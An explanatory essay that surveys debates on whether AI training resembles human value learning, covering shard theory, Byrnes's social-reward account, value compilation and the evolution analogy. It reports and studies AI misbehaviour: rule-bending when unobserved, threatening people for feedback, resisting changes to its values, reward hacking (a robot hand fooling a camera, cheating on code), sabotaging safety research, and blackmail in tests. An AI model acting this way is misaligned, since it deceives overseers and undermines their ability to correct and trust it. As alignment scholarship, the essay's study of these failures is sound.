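Reinforcement is probably only part of how people acquire values. It is hard to say how large a part, because the tendency to learn from others may be innate. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, discusses the proposal that people have inborn emotional learning mechanisms that let them acquire cultural values quickly. On that view, people inherit a readiness to care about values that come largely from their culture.

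If Millidge is right, premise 5 looks more plausible, because language models learn from an enormous record of human culture, which contains much of the material people's values come from. But it is possible to know what a society values without being moved by it, as a successful con artist understands honesty without being honest.

### The case for specific social rewards

Byrnes accepts much of shard theory's picture of the brain. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex, and a part that genes specify in detail, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part supplies the innate rewards. Byrnes differs in thinking that some of these rewards are specifically social, and that compassion, friendship and a sense of fairness depend on them.

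*Social drives 1* traces much of human social life to a single hypothetical circuit and separates its output into four kinds of reward. Sympathy reward makes other people's joys and sufferings matter to us, and approval reward makes it pleasant to be liked or admired. The other two, schadenfreude and provocation, belong to the hostile side of human nature, so an engineer who copied the whole circuit would also copy a capacity for spite.

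Any such circuit faces the problem that Turner and Pope raised, since genes can't specify where a brain will store its concept of another person. To get round this, Byrnes proposes that crude built-in detectors in the brainstem, which respond to things like human faces, voices and touch, train a second system to recognise the thoughts that go with having another person there. When nobody is present, the training pauses, but the second system still reacts to thoughts, so it can produce real distress at the suffering of somebody who is only imagined. Neuroscientists have not yet worked out these mechanisms, so the proposal is a hypothesis, but it shows how genes could influence a learned concept without locating it in advance.

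In his thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth, pressing the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would find out.

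Byrnes compares himself with an AI whose reward depends only on what its trainers can observe. When the AI bends a rule without being caught, it is rewarded and becomes slightly more inclined to bend rules. Each success makes a bigger violation more likely. Byrnes doesn't develop this tendency because he finds the thought of the dying aliens unpleasant in itself, as unpleasant as stubbing a toe, whereas the AI is penalized only if somebody catches it.

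Turner and Pope's account of the drowning child and Byrnes's account of the aliens both start from learning that happens face to face. Turner and Pope use that original context to explain why concern is weaker at a distance, while Byrnes uses the pause in training to explain why it doesn't disappear. People give some money to strangers overseas, but not very much, which offers some support for both accounts. One man's confident prediction of how he would treat Omega's aliens adds little to this evidence.

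Byrnes is also less confident than Turner that an agent will keep pursuing juice rather than reward. He thinks continued learning tends to bring an agent's desires closer to its reward function, including any errors in that function. If human feedback is the reward, an AI might eventually discover that it can get better feedback by threatening people. In his view, the pause in training that protects human compassion is an exception to this tendency, and AI developers would have to deliberately build in something similar.

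### Whether AI training has the needed ingredient

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes applies this to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. An AI that could run a company for years or invent new fields of science must have some way of finding actions that work. He thinks there are only two ways. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. The other is imitating people who already know what to do.

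Byrnes expects a search for effective actions to be ruthless unless something prevents it, because any action that works is a candidate. A rule that lying is bad easily turns into a rule that getting caught lying is bad. People search for effective actions too, but evolution gave them social instincts that restrain them. Language models are not ruthless, he argues, because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless either. He expects this protection to disappear on the way to superintelligence, whether developers switch to another kind of AI or change language models so that they can make discoveries far beyond their training data.

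One reader objected that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning on language models, and that a model that starts out imitating humans might keep human-like goals as it becomes more consequentialist, since humans combine the two. Byrnes replied that if a group of AIs spent the equivalent of centuries making discoveries on their own, the influence of the original human text would fade, and whatever process selected their new ideas would become the main influence. This is plausible over centuries, but it gives little idea of how much would fade during a few months of training. The argument also assumes that the AIs would do nothing to preserve the values they already had, although Byrnes expects advanced AIs to resist changes to their desires by default.

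Experiments on language models suggest that values acquired through imitation can generalize very broadly, for better or worse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research, but that much of this wider misbehaviour went away if its instructions had told it that cheating was acceptable.

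In both cases, what the model learned from the behaviour depended heavily on what the behaviour appeared to mean. This somewhat resembles human learning and fits Millidge's idea of values as webs of associated concepts. It is also a reason not to dismiss premise 5 just because language models lack a brainstem. These associations might extend a little training in honesty into general decency, but they also made a model generally malicious after a little training on bad code.

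Shard theory's developers also reply to Byrnes that AI developers get to choose the rewards. Human rewards didn't evolve to make people safe, but an AI developer can reinforce cooperation directly. One of shard theory's developers has also argued that if the theory is true, something like training on human feedback is the only process known to have produced human-compatible values. Anyone who claims that such training can't work would have to explain why it worked for humans.

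Byrnes doubts that people's ratings of an AI's answers resemble human rewards, and that doubt applies here too. Such ratings are more like a parent's praise, which twin studies suggest does little to explain how adults turn out. But an AI has no innate rewards to compete with the developer's, so the developer's influence should be much stronger, which also gives the developer's mistakes more effect. In one case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it.

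Premise 5 therefore depends on which part of human development is most responsible for making people kind. If prediction and a few simple rewards are enough, then current training already resembles human learning in the relevant way. If culture matters most, language models have already learned much of it, though later training might weaken its influence. If Byrnes is right about social rewards, the human case would be evidence only about an AI that had something equivalent.

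Making the reward depend on the AI's thoughts would not be enough, because curiosity is also such a reward and Byrnes expects it to make an AI harder to align. Even approval reward leaves some human behaviour unexplained. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader pointed out that approval might keep people punishing those who break social norms, but that something else must have got them started. Byrnes replied that social customs might first arise for other reasons and only later gain people's approval. If so, a developer who wanted an AI to learn human-like norms might have to reproduce part of the society as well as the reward.

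## Why learned values might not seek extremes

Premise 3 is that human values, however people acquire them, do not push any single thing to an extreme. Turner defended a version of this in a 2022 essay. He thinks the worry about extremes depends on a mistaken idea of values, in which an agent has a scoring rule and searches for whatever scores highest. If that were right, any flaw in the rule would be dangerous, because a strong enough search would find it. Turner argues that learned values don't work like this, so they can be flawed and still lead to good decisions.

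### The candy example

His example is a person who likes candy. On his account, this liking is a shard made up of perhaps a few thousand small rules formed by a lifetime of rewards. One rule makes the person reach for candy when they see it. Another makes getting candy a subgoal when the person is hungry, has low blood sugar and is already forming a plan that could lead to some. A third makes the person's mouth water at the word "candy". Deleting the third rule, or slightly changing how hungry the person must be for the second to apply, would still leave the person with an ordinary liking for candy.

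If an agent uses a scoring rule to pick the best of all possible plans, one absurd plan with a wrongly high score is enough to ruin the result. The rule therefore has to be robust, meaning it gives sensible answers even to inputs designed to fool it. A shard has much more room for error because it only has to work in the situations its owner actually gets into. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, his other values will lead him to avoid the house and try to get rid of the tendency.

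Some changes would matter a great deal, though. Swapping a person's concept of candy for the concept of a flower would make them eat flowers when hungry. One reader asked how anyone could know that strengthening an AI's candy shard wouldn't, at some point, make it favour killing everyone and taking their candy. Turner agreed that such sudden shifts are a key source of danger, and said he wanted to find out which changes cause them. The candy example therefore shows that a value can have harmless flaws, but not how to tell in advance which flaws are harmless.

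Turner also says that "maximizing a value" is, taken literally, a type error. Programmers use this term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a word. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so maximizing it means finding the outcome with the highest number. A shard takes in a mental context and makes some actions more likely, and it may not produce a number to maximize. The closest literal equivalent would be finding whatever makes the candy neurons fire fastest, which would probably be some bizarre stimulus rather than a future full of candy.

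He admits that this is a little pedantic, since most people who talk about maximizing their values mean doing as well as possible by what they care about. That ordinary meaning is the one that matters for safety. An agent that doesn't represent candy as a number might still prefer more candy to less whenever it had the choice, and it would then act much like a maximizer. So the type error shows that having a value doesn't automatically lead to extremes, but it leaves open how often a powerful agent would end up there anyway.

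### Two schoolchildren

Turner's other main example is a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. Turner calls the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child.

Evaluation-child and value-child would behave alike on most days, but evaluation-child benefits whenever his mother's rating is too high. If she finds the gym teacher attractive and therefore overrates any plan involving gym, he has a reason to choose gym. As he gets cleverer he can think of more plans, and she would have to rate all of them correctly to keep him working. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as itself. Value-child doesn't need such an evaluator, because fooling his mother wouldn't help him work hard.

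In Turner's account of value-child's first morning, the boy's friends come over and start talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in maths, where he wants to pay attention, so he asks another boy about problem three and walks away. He plans ahead and compares options, but he doesn't search for the plan he would rate most highly. Turner describes this by saying that values steer optimization and are not its target. Value-child wants to work hard, so he uses his planning ability to change what happens in class, whereas evaluation-child uses the same ability to look for weaknesses in his mother's judgement.

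The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether this difference shows up in how an agent works. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent thinks of five changes to its current plan, predicts their consequences, adopts a change that would lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it can't find an improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary goal-directed agent, and asked why it didn't count as trying to get a high score from its own diamond-counting module.

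Turner conceded that he didn't have an exact definition, but said the two kinds of agent would think of different plans because they had learned from different rewards. An agent rewarded in training for making diamonds would come up with plans about diamonds, while one rewarded for high ratings would come up with plans about the evaluator, such as studying how it works. This is a real difference, and it makes the contrast between the children depend heavily on which plans occur to them.

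### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Turner connects evaluation-child's behaviour to the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They imagine three options that are all worth exactly zero. Somebody estimates the value of each, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three will be 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Similarly, a contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has often underestimated the cost.

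The more options there are, the more overrated the best-looking one tends to be.

| Number of equally good options | Average overrating of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values for small numbers of options. For up to a hundred million options, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula

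overrating ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴,

where *n* is the number of options. It comes within about 0.01 of every figure in the table.

An agent that chooses among five plans is therefore less exposed to errors in its own evaluations than one that searches a million. Turner gives an example from his own work. If he is grumpy when he considers the second of three research projects, he may wrongly reject it, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

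Despite these numbers, searching a million plans can still lead to a better choice than searching five. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision a bad one. In the table every option is equally good, so choosing an overrated one is no worse than choosing any other. If the options' true values vary as much as the errors do, and both are normally distributed, then on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The best-looking of five is then expected to be 0.82 standard deviations better than the average option, and the best-looking of a million 3.44, so the wider search gives a better result even though it leads to more disappointment. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper confirms that expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move further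 apart. An option that is far better than the rest will probably win even without a lucky error.

A wide search is disastrous only if some of the errors are far larger than a normal distribution would produce, which is the danger of long tails that El-Mhamdi and Hoang identified. Turner has in mind errors caused by plans that corrupt the judgement of whoever considers them. One of his examples is a plan to build a superintelligence so persuasive that imagining it in enough detail would convince the agent to build it.

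Suppose one plan in 100,000 is like this and would outscore any honest plan. An agent that considers five random plans has a 0.005 per cent chance of finding one. An agent that considers a million has a 99.995 per cent chance, and will then choose it. The frequency is invented, but the example shows why searching every plan could be much worse than choosing among a few.

A standard remedy for the ordinary curse is to discount high estimates. When true values and errors vary equally, the right correction is to halve the winner's apparent advantage. Arbital objects that the discount depends on assumptions about how large the errors are, and that a wide enough search will find the places where those assumptions are badly wrong.

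### How an agent might avoid fooling itself

Considering only a few plans at a time isn't enough protection on its own. An agent that considers five new plans on each of 20,000 occasions considers 100,000 in total. At the same invented frequency, it has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one corrupting plan. Turner's diamond program also keeps making improvements until it can't find any more, and many small improvements can take it far from where it started. The optimizer in Neth's example gave up all its beauty this way.

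Turner's main answer is that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, has some control over which plans it considers. Deciding what to think about next is a decision like any other, so the agent's values influence it too. An agent that wants diamonds could consider spending the next hour imagining a superintelligence that is trying to manipulate it. It will probably predict that it would be deceived and make few diamonds, so it will think about better ways of making diamonds instead.

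In Turner's illustration, the manipulative plan would get the highest score a computer can store if the agent examined it. But the agent first has to decide whether to examine it, and deciding to do so scores −1, so it never does. Evaluation-child has no such reason to avoid examining such plans, because he wants a plan that would fool the evaluator.

This seems right about the agent's motivation, and Byrnes's avoidance of cigarettes is a similar human case. But the agent has to recognise the danger from a rough description before it looks closely, and some traps may look harmless until it is too late. Turner accepts that an agent can fool itself by accident, or that an enemy who controls what it sees can fool it. He claims only that the agent won't search for ways to fool itself.

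Turner also considers an objection he imagines Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raising. As an AI improves itself, it will consider more options, which might bring the curse back, and it would have to solve its own alignment problem when designing its successors. He replies that an agent that cares about diamonds would not want to become "smarter" in a way that led it to delude itself, and that it would have advantages over human developers in solving this problem. That is plausible for an agent that already understands itself well. An agent that was much better at inventing plans than at predicting its own mistakes would be in more danger, and nothing in the argument guarantees that the two abilities will develop together.

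### Strong selection by other means

Shah's broader objection is that an agent's inner workings may matter less than Turner thinks. People want AI to do things they can't do themselves, so its plans will have to be unusually effective. Such plans are rare, and any process that finds them is selecting very strongly for some criterion. If that criterion is slightly wrong, the outcome could be bad whether the agent was pursuing ratings or acting on a value. The same applies to an agent that chooses among only three plans, if a powerful process has already picked those three from a vast number of possibilities.

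He asks why the mother wouldn't end up with an "almost-value-child", who cares about doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, without deceiving himself or anybody else.

Turner replied that a value can be imperfect without being disastrous. A person who loves pink diamonds and a person who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI that wanted high ratings for its diamond plans might never make any. Turner also argued that people's values keep changing slightly, so if love for one's mother had to be exactly right to count, hardly anyone could have loved their mother for more than an hour.

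Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect, but said the same of evaluators, which only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit their errors. Losing one of a shard's many rules is usually harmless, but he was concerned that training could add a wrong one. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an AI for producing the pictures. Or the trainer might reward the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" because it led to diamonds at the time, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz. If values drive the optimization, as Turner says, then a wrong value will drive it as strongly as a right one.

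Another critic argued that Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose a programmer and an AI have slightly different ideas of what a diamond is. The AI might then find a way to make lots of diamonds that it considers clever and the programmer considers a loophole. Turner answered that a difference in values isn't the same as exploitation. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for drinks that Turner would consider overrated. But a father and child can each have their own drink, and their difference in taste would matter more if one of them controlled all the coffee. Turner granted that an AI that wants paperclips would systematically choose plans that are bad for humans, who want love.

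Shah's objection seems to succeed against the claim that training the right value is easy, but Turner says he doesn't believe that claim. He still has a good case that an agent with roughly the right value has a margin of safety that evaluation-child lacks. The size of that margin probably depends on the kind of flaw. For example, an agent meant to value diamonds in general would still produce them if it preferred pink ones, but not if it preferred anything transparent.

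### Whether planning turns values into one goal

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, accepts that shard theory describes most people well most of the time, but he thinks it describes an early stage of an agent's development. He expects a sufficiently capable agent to work out what its shards are for, combine them into a single goal and then maximize it.

In Ruthenis's model, an agent begins with habits that each respond to part of its picture of the world. Training then gives it a general planner, which can search for actions that would bring about any specified outcome. At first the habits set the planner's goals. But the habits contain useful knowledge that the planner can't read directly, so it infers explicit goals from when they become active and what they achieve. It then uses those goals to infer more general ones. Ruthenis calls this process value compilation. As the planner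 improves, it increasingly sets its own tasks.

For example, a person camping in a forest at night hears a crunching sound and feels alarmed. On reflection, they realise that the alarm protects them from ambush, and that they want to avoid ambushes. They can now plan ahead by not camping next to a noisy waterfall. Combining this goal with others, they may conclude that they want to avoid death, and eventually that they care about human prosperity in general.

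This is often an improvement. Ruthenis imagines value-child spending a pandemic on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother. The habits he formed at school are of little use there, because his lessons are now recordings that he can always put off. If he has made "work hard" an explicit goal, he can look out for new distractions and plan around them. Ruthenis thinks an agent that did no compilation would be unable to carry its values into unfamiliar situations. If so, premises 2 and 3 are in tension, because the process that lets values generalize sensibly might also push them to extremes.

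An agent that reinterprets its values may stop caring about the things it started with. Ruthenis describes a vain man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows. Once he decides that he really valued status, he would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. Similarly, a kind person who avoids killing, cheers people up and is a good friend might decide that all of this serves human welfare. They might then adopt utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and follow it into well-intentioned extremism. An AI that cared about people might likewise decide that they were only one example of something more abstract, and replace them.

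The order of events could matter too. Someone who reads about spiders in a country with very few may conclude that they love them, then move abroad and discover that being near one terrifies them. If they had met spiders earlier, they might have formed a more lukewarm opinion. The same starting values could therefore lead to quite different theories, making the result hard for a developer to predict.

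One defender of shard theory replied that the planner has no motives of its own. A person can decide to check every plan for spiders, but they will drop a plan that contains spiders only if something in them dislikes spiders. A person also adopts an explicit goal only because of values they already have, and those values will usually oppose a theory that would abolish them. Someone who values time with their family won't first spend several years working out an exact formula for how good family time is.

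Ruthenis answered that people can act on desires they don't feel at the time, as when someone with nausea orders a cake for the following week. He took this as a sign that some part of the mind plans for the others, and he expected that part to take over more of the planning as an agent matures. When Turner asked why a shard that valued humans would support a plan in which people died, Ruthenis said it wouldn't, but he thought the planner would overrule it, much as someone who knows there are no predators in a forest ignores their alarm at a noise. He admitted he wasn't sure what mechanism would make a planner behave this way.

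The disagreement is partly about whether a separate planner exists. The defender thinks planning consists of shards repeatedly responding to one another's outputs, so there is no separate planner that could take control from them. Ruthenis thinks general planning is a distinct ability that could serve any goal. He also appeals to coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if it were maximizing a single utility function. The defender replied that these theorems apply only to an agent's choices, not to the machinery that produces them.

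Even if values combine into one goal, that goal need not be extreme in any one respect. An optimizer that pursued both happiness and beauty in Neth's example would have kept plenty of each. So combining values is dangerous mainly when it drops or distorts something that mattered. Ruthenis concedes that a combined goal might have limits, such as 1,000 ice creams, but he expects the agent would then try to be as certain as possible of reaching that limit, like the agent that keeps refilling its cauldron.

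The two sides disagree about what humans, who provide some evidence here, show. The defender would bet that few people abandon "don't kill" and "be a good friend" when they become reflective adults. He suspects that even many self-described utilitarians still make nearly all their decisions as they did before. Ruthenis replies that these people aren't taking their theories seriously, and that a superintelligence would. He adds that no human has finished compiling their values, so nobody has seen where the process leads.

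Ruthenis found one encouraging pattern in people who keep to moral rules, such as never killing an innocent person, even when they can't answer an argument for breaking them. These people have stopped the process partway through. He thought developers might be able to make an AI stop at a similar point, and called the idea promising at first glance. Knowing why some people stop there and others don't would help, and Turner and Pope wanted researchers to ask this sort of question about humans.

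### Good values and unexploited values

Turner says an agent that acts on learned values can still be dangerous. He says that if developers train a superintelligent agent that mainly values something like paperclips and doesn't care about people, everyone will die. That agent would protect its values as carefully as any other agent would. It would refuse to think about plans that might trick it into overestimating the number of paperclips, which would make it more dangerous because it would waste less effort on mistakes.

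An agent can therefore avoid exploiting its own values without having good values. Almost any reflective agent has a reason to avoid fooling itself, whatever it wants. A person who avoids flatterers to protect their judgement might still be cruel. Human self-restraint of this kind supports Turner's account of how values work, but it provides little evidence about whether powerful people would be kind.

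The optimizer's curse involves an error, because the agent overestimates how much its chosen option is worth to it. An agent that wants molecular smiley faces need not be making an error, so reflecting on its mistakes would not stop it. The only part of Turner's argument that applies here is the point about type errors. But if Ruthenis is right, even Pope's dog-lover, given enough time and intelligence, might develop a theory of what they had loved about dogs and find that something else satisfied it better.

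## Whether humanity's departure from evolution's goal counts against the argument

Turner and Pope treat humans as an example of training that worked, while Yudkowsky and Soares treat them as a failure. Natural selection shaped the human mind only for success at passing on genes, yet people use contraception. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, humans are a reason to expect that AIs will also end up wanting something their makers did not intend.

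### Contraception and ice cream

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations through the individual's own children or through relatives. A child inherits half of a parent's genes, and a niece shares about a quarter of her aunt's. An aunt who helps two extra nieces survive therefore adds as much to her fitness as having one extra child would.

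Hardly anyone cares about their genetic fitness. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, illustrates this with thought experiments. Suppose someone offers to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves the same purposes by calculation, such as leading them to safe places with plenty of food. The person would also get just enough extra attractiveness to make up for any partners the change might put off. Although an agent that wanted only fitness would accept, most people would refuse. They would be even less tempted to die at once so that a being made from their atoms could spread their genes as effectively as possible.

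People care about their children, which looks fairly close to caring about fitness. Love for children and the spread of genes have gone together because children have always had genes, but technology could separate the two. Soares doubts that parents would stop loving children who gave up their genomes and moved to silicon.

A comment on the essay adds that evolutionary psychologists settled this point long ago. Biologists used to model animals as if they were trying to maximize fitness, a useful simplification. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced this with a model of many specialized adaptations that respond to things like food, mates and kin.

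Soares distinguishes this from a more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's values included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. His main reason, which is also the one behind extremal Goodhart, is that similar goals tend to lead to different outcomes when an agent pursues them hard. Yudkowsky, quoted in Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), also argues that training corrects beliefs better than values. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, so training can correct it, but training cannot reveal that a value differs from the intended one if the two agree in every training case. On this view, human abilities carried over from the savanna to the Moon landings, but the match between human behaviour and fitness did not. Soares calls the corresponding moment in AI development the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities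 suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not.

The chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) draws a comparison with evolution. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* presents this comparison as a warning against the intuition that developers who keep selecting friendly AIs will end up with friendly AIs. One of the book's examples is ice cream. Yudkowsky has pointed out that human ancestors ate things like honey and gazelle, and that nothing around them combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream does. Someone who watched those ancestors and knew what selection favoured would have found it very hard to predict ice cream. The book concludes that the preferences of a mature AI will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

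### Evolution and a single lifetime

Two processes, each with its own training signal, shape human values. Evolution selected for fitness over many generations and produced people who want things other than fitness. Innate rewards then shape each person's values within one lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution, while Turner and Pope argue from learning within a lifetime, so much of the dispute is about which process is more like training an AI.

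Pope thinks human learning within a lifetime is clearly better evidence than evolution about how an AI's values will relate to its training. He once estimated that human learning should get about 66 per cent of the weight in predicting this, evolution 4 per cent, and other sources, such as economics and experiments on neural networks, the rest. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply.

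People's values also differ from the rewards they receive during their lifetimes. Most people would turn down an electrode that stimulated their brain's reward system, so they are not maximizing reward any more than they are maximizing fitness. Pope agrees and considers this good news, since a powerful AI that always sought reward would probably try to wirehead. He claims that lifetime rewards and learned values are related in a *predictable* way, as in the case of the dog-lover. Neither evolution nor lifetime learning produces values that exactly match its training signal, so the argument depends on whether developers can predict the values that training will produce.

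### Three levels of a learning system

Pope explains why evolution is a poor guide by dividing any learning system into three levels.

| What the level does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connectome (the pattern of connections between neurons) | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activations (the firing of neurons) | Activations (temporary numbers inside the network) |

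Evolution acts almost entirely on the genome. It can change what a person finds rewarding, but it can't directly adjust the values in their connectome, the network of connections between their neurons. Pope compares evolution's task to landing an aeroplane at a particular airport when one can only choose the shape of the fuselage before take-off and doesn't know where the airport is. By contrast, developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights, where the AI's values are stored.

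Early humans also had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so no reward could strengthen their thoughts about it. It would have been an enormous coincidence if rewards that worked well for them had also made modern people care about fitness once biologists described it. An AI trained on human writing will presumably have a concept of human values during training, so rewards can strengthen thoughts that involve it.

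One critic replied that the missing concept can't be the main explanation, because early humans understood what grandchildren were. A person who cared only about having as many grandchildren as possible would probably have had more of them, yet evolution didn't produce such people. This is a good objection to the point about concepts, but it may support Pope's larger argument. If genes can't locate a learned concept of death, as he and Turner argued, they would have the same trouble with a learned concept of grandchildren. Gradient descent doesn't work through a genome, so it doesn't face that obstacle.

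Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar reply to the book. They compare evolution to an algorithm that designs other training algorithms. Knowing what the outer algorithm selects for does little to help predict the quirks of a network trained by one of the inner algorithms. The network's behaviour is much easier to predict from the data and objective used to train it directly. Their human example is a child raised in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, who will very probably grow up to agree.

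The prediction is reasonable for one child, but it fails over a longer period. Much of medieval Europe condemned lending at interest, and many descendants of those Europeans have mortgages. Developers who train a model and watch it for a few months are more like the parents. But if AIs teach other AIs for many generations, the history of Europe may be the better comparison.

Barnett and colleagues also object that the book has almost no evidence from real AI systems. Its online supplement lists cases such as models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users, and presents them as signs of alien drives. The critics answer that these are all recognisably human faults. Their answer supports premise 5, that AI training resembles human learning, but it does little to show that AIs could safely be given power, because a human fault can also be dangerous in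 a very powerful agent. A reader of their essay similarly said that a single human who became superintelligent would probably be dangerous.

### Whether evolution is any evidence at all

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) goes further and says that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps. All that other manufacturers can learn from this about preventing explosions is not to use landmines.

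In Pope's account, the hidden danger in evolution was a huge imbalance between how fast brains learn and how fast evolution does. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes a single step. For most animals, death erases nearly everything the brain has learned. Once humans could pass on even a small part of their learning through culture, their abilities grew far faster than evolution could adjust their rewards. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

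To repeat humanity's departure from evolution's goal, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective did not include human values, put billions of times as much optimization into its learning as went into designing it, and never intervene. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, if only because it would be a very inefficient way to build a capable AI.

In his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the general principle. He argues that if a case stopped being evidence once someone had explained its mechanism, and the mechanism did not directly apply to AI, people would have to throw out nearly every argument from past examples. He seems right, since an explained case can still show that a kind of failure is possible and suggest where to look for others. But Pope has given good reasons to think that evolution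 provides little evidence of how *likely* the failure is in AI.

Pope also reinterprets the ice cream example. A modern person learns to like ice cream by eating it, much as the baby learned to like juice. The modern person never learned a value from eating gazelle, so no such value could have generalized badly. Pope therefore describes ancient and modern humans as two training runs of much the same learner in different surroundings, which makes their different tastes in food unsurprising. Alignment researchers, by contrast, fear that a single trained system will behave well in training and badly afterwards. A closer human parallel might be somebody who grows up among trustworthy people and then moves to a dangerous place, where their trusting habits make them easy to rob.

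Pope's practical lesson is that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows. Contraception shows a further difficulty, because sex with contraception is still rewarding even though it no longer leads to the children that explain why selection favoured the reward. To withhold the reward in those cases, a designer would have had to foresee contraception or intervene when people began to use it.

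### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, but he thinks part of the objection still holds. He makes the case with a story about a demigod named Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to have about as much genetic fitness as possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food and an aversion to injury. After testing and adjusting the design in Africa, she leaves and returns in 2025.

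Everyone in the story learns their values from rewards within a lifetime, which is the relation Pope prefers to reason from, but the results still surprise Ev. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter, while others take drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them or satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Byrnes remarks that if people had really wanted fitness, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. In Ev's tests, they had behaved roughly as if they wanted fitness, although none of them had the concept. Their lack of that goal mattered much more once they could transform their surroundings.

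Like Ev, AI developers have to choose many of the rewards before anyone knows what options the AI will eventually have. A capable AI may also keep learning after training ends. Byrnes points out that mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering options that its training never covered.

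This weakens Pope's distinction between two training runs and one run that goes wrong. An agent that never stops learning can form new values in a new environment while its old ones are being tested there. An AI that invented its own equivalent of ice cream could come to value it without any developer deciding to reward that.

Byrnes also notes that many of the things that surprise Ev, including ice cream, television and fentanyl, trigger innate rewards more directly than anything before them. He accepts that an individual can know about cocaine and not want it, as Turner's account predicts. But he thinks cultures with enough time and technology often drift towards such things anyway. If so, an AI's present lack of interest in its reward signal may not reliably predict what its successors will want.

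Developers have an obvious advantage over Ev because they can stay to inspect an AI as it works, correct it and try again. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate stage in which AIs, like Microsoft today, are hard to control but can't take over the world. They think developers will learn from their mistakes during that stage. A reader of Byrnes's review added that AI developers can specify what they want in far more detail than Ev could. She had to rely on things like a taste for sugar, whereas language models learn from court judgments, philosophy books and millions of personal stories.

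Millidge has also argued that good values can extend further than abilities, since it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he opposes super-plagues but has no idea how to make one. An AI that had learned human preferences could apply them to inventions no human had thought of.

Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a considerable difference. He doubts whether people could keep up with an AI that was developing new ideas by itself, and whether its original motives would survive repeated changes in how it understood the world. In January 2025 he thought publicly available models did very little open-ended learning of this kind, so he didn't regard their good behaviour as a test.

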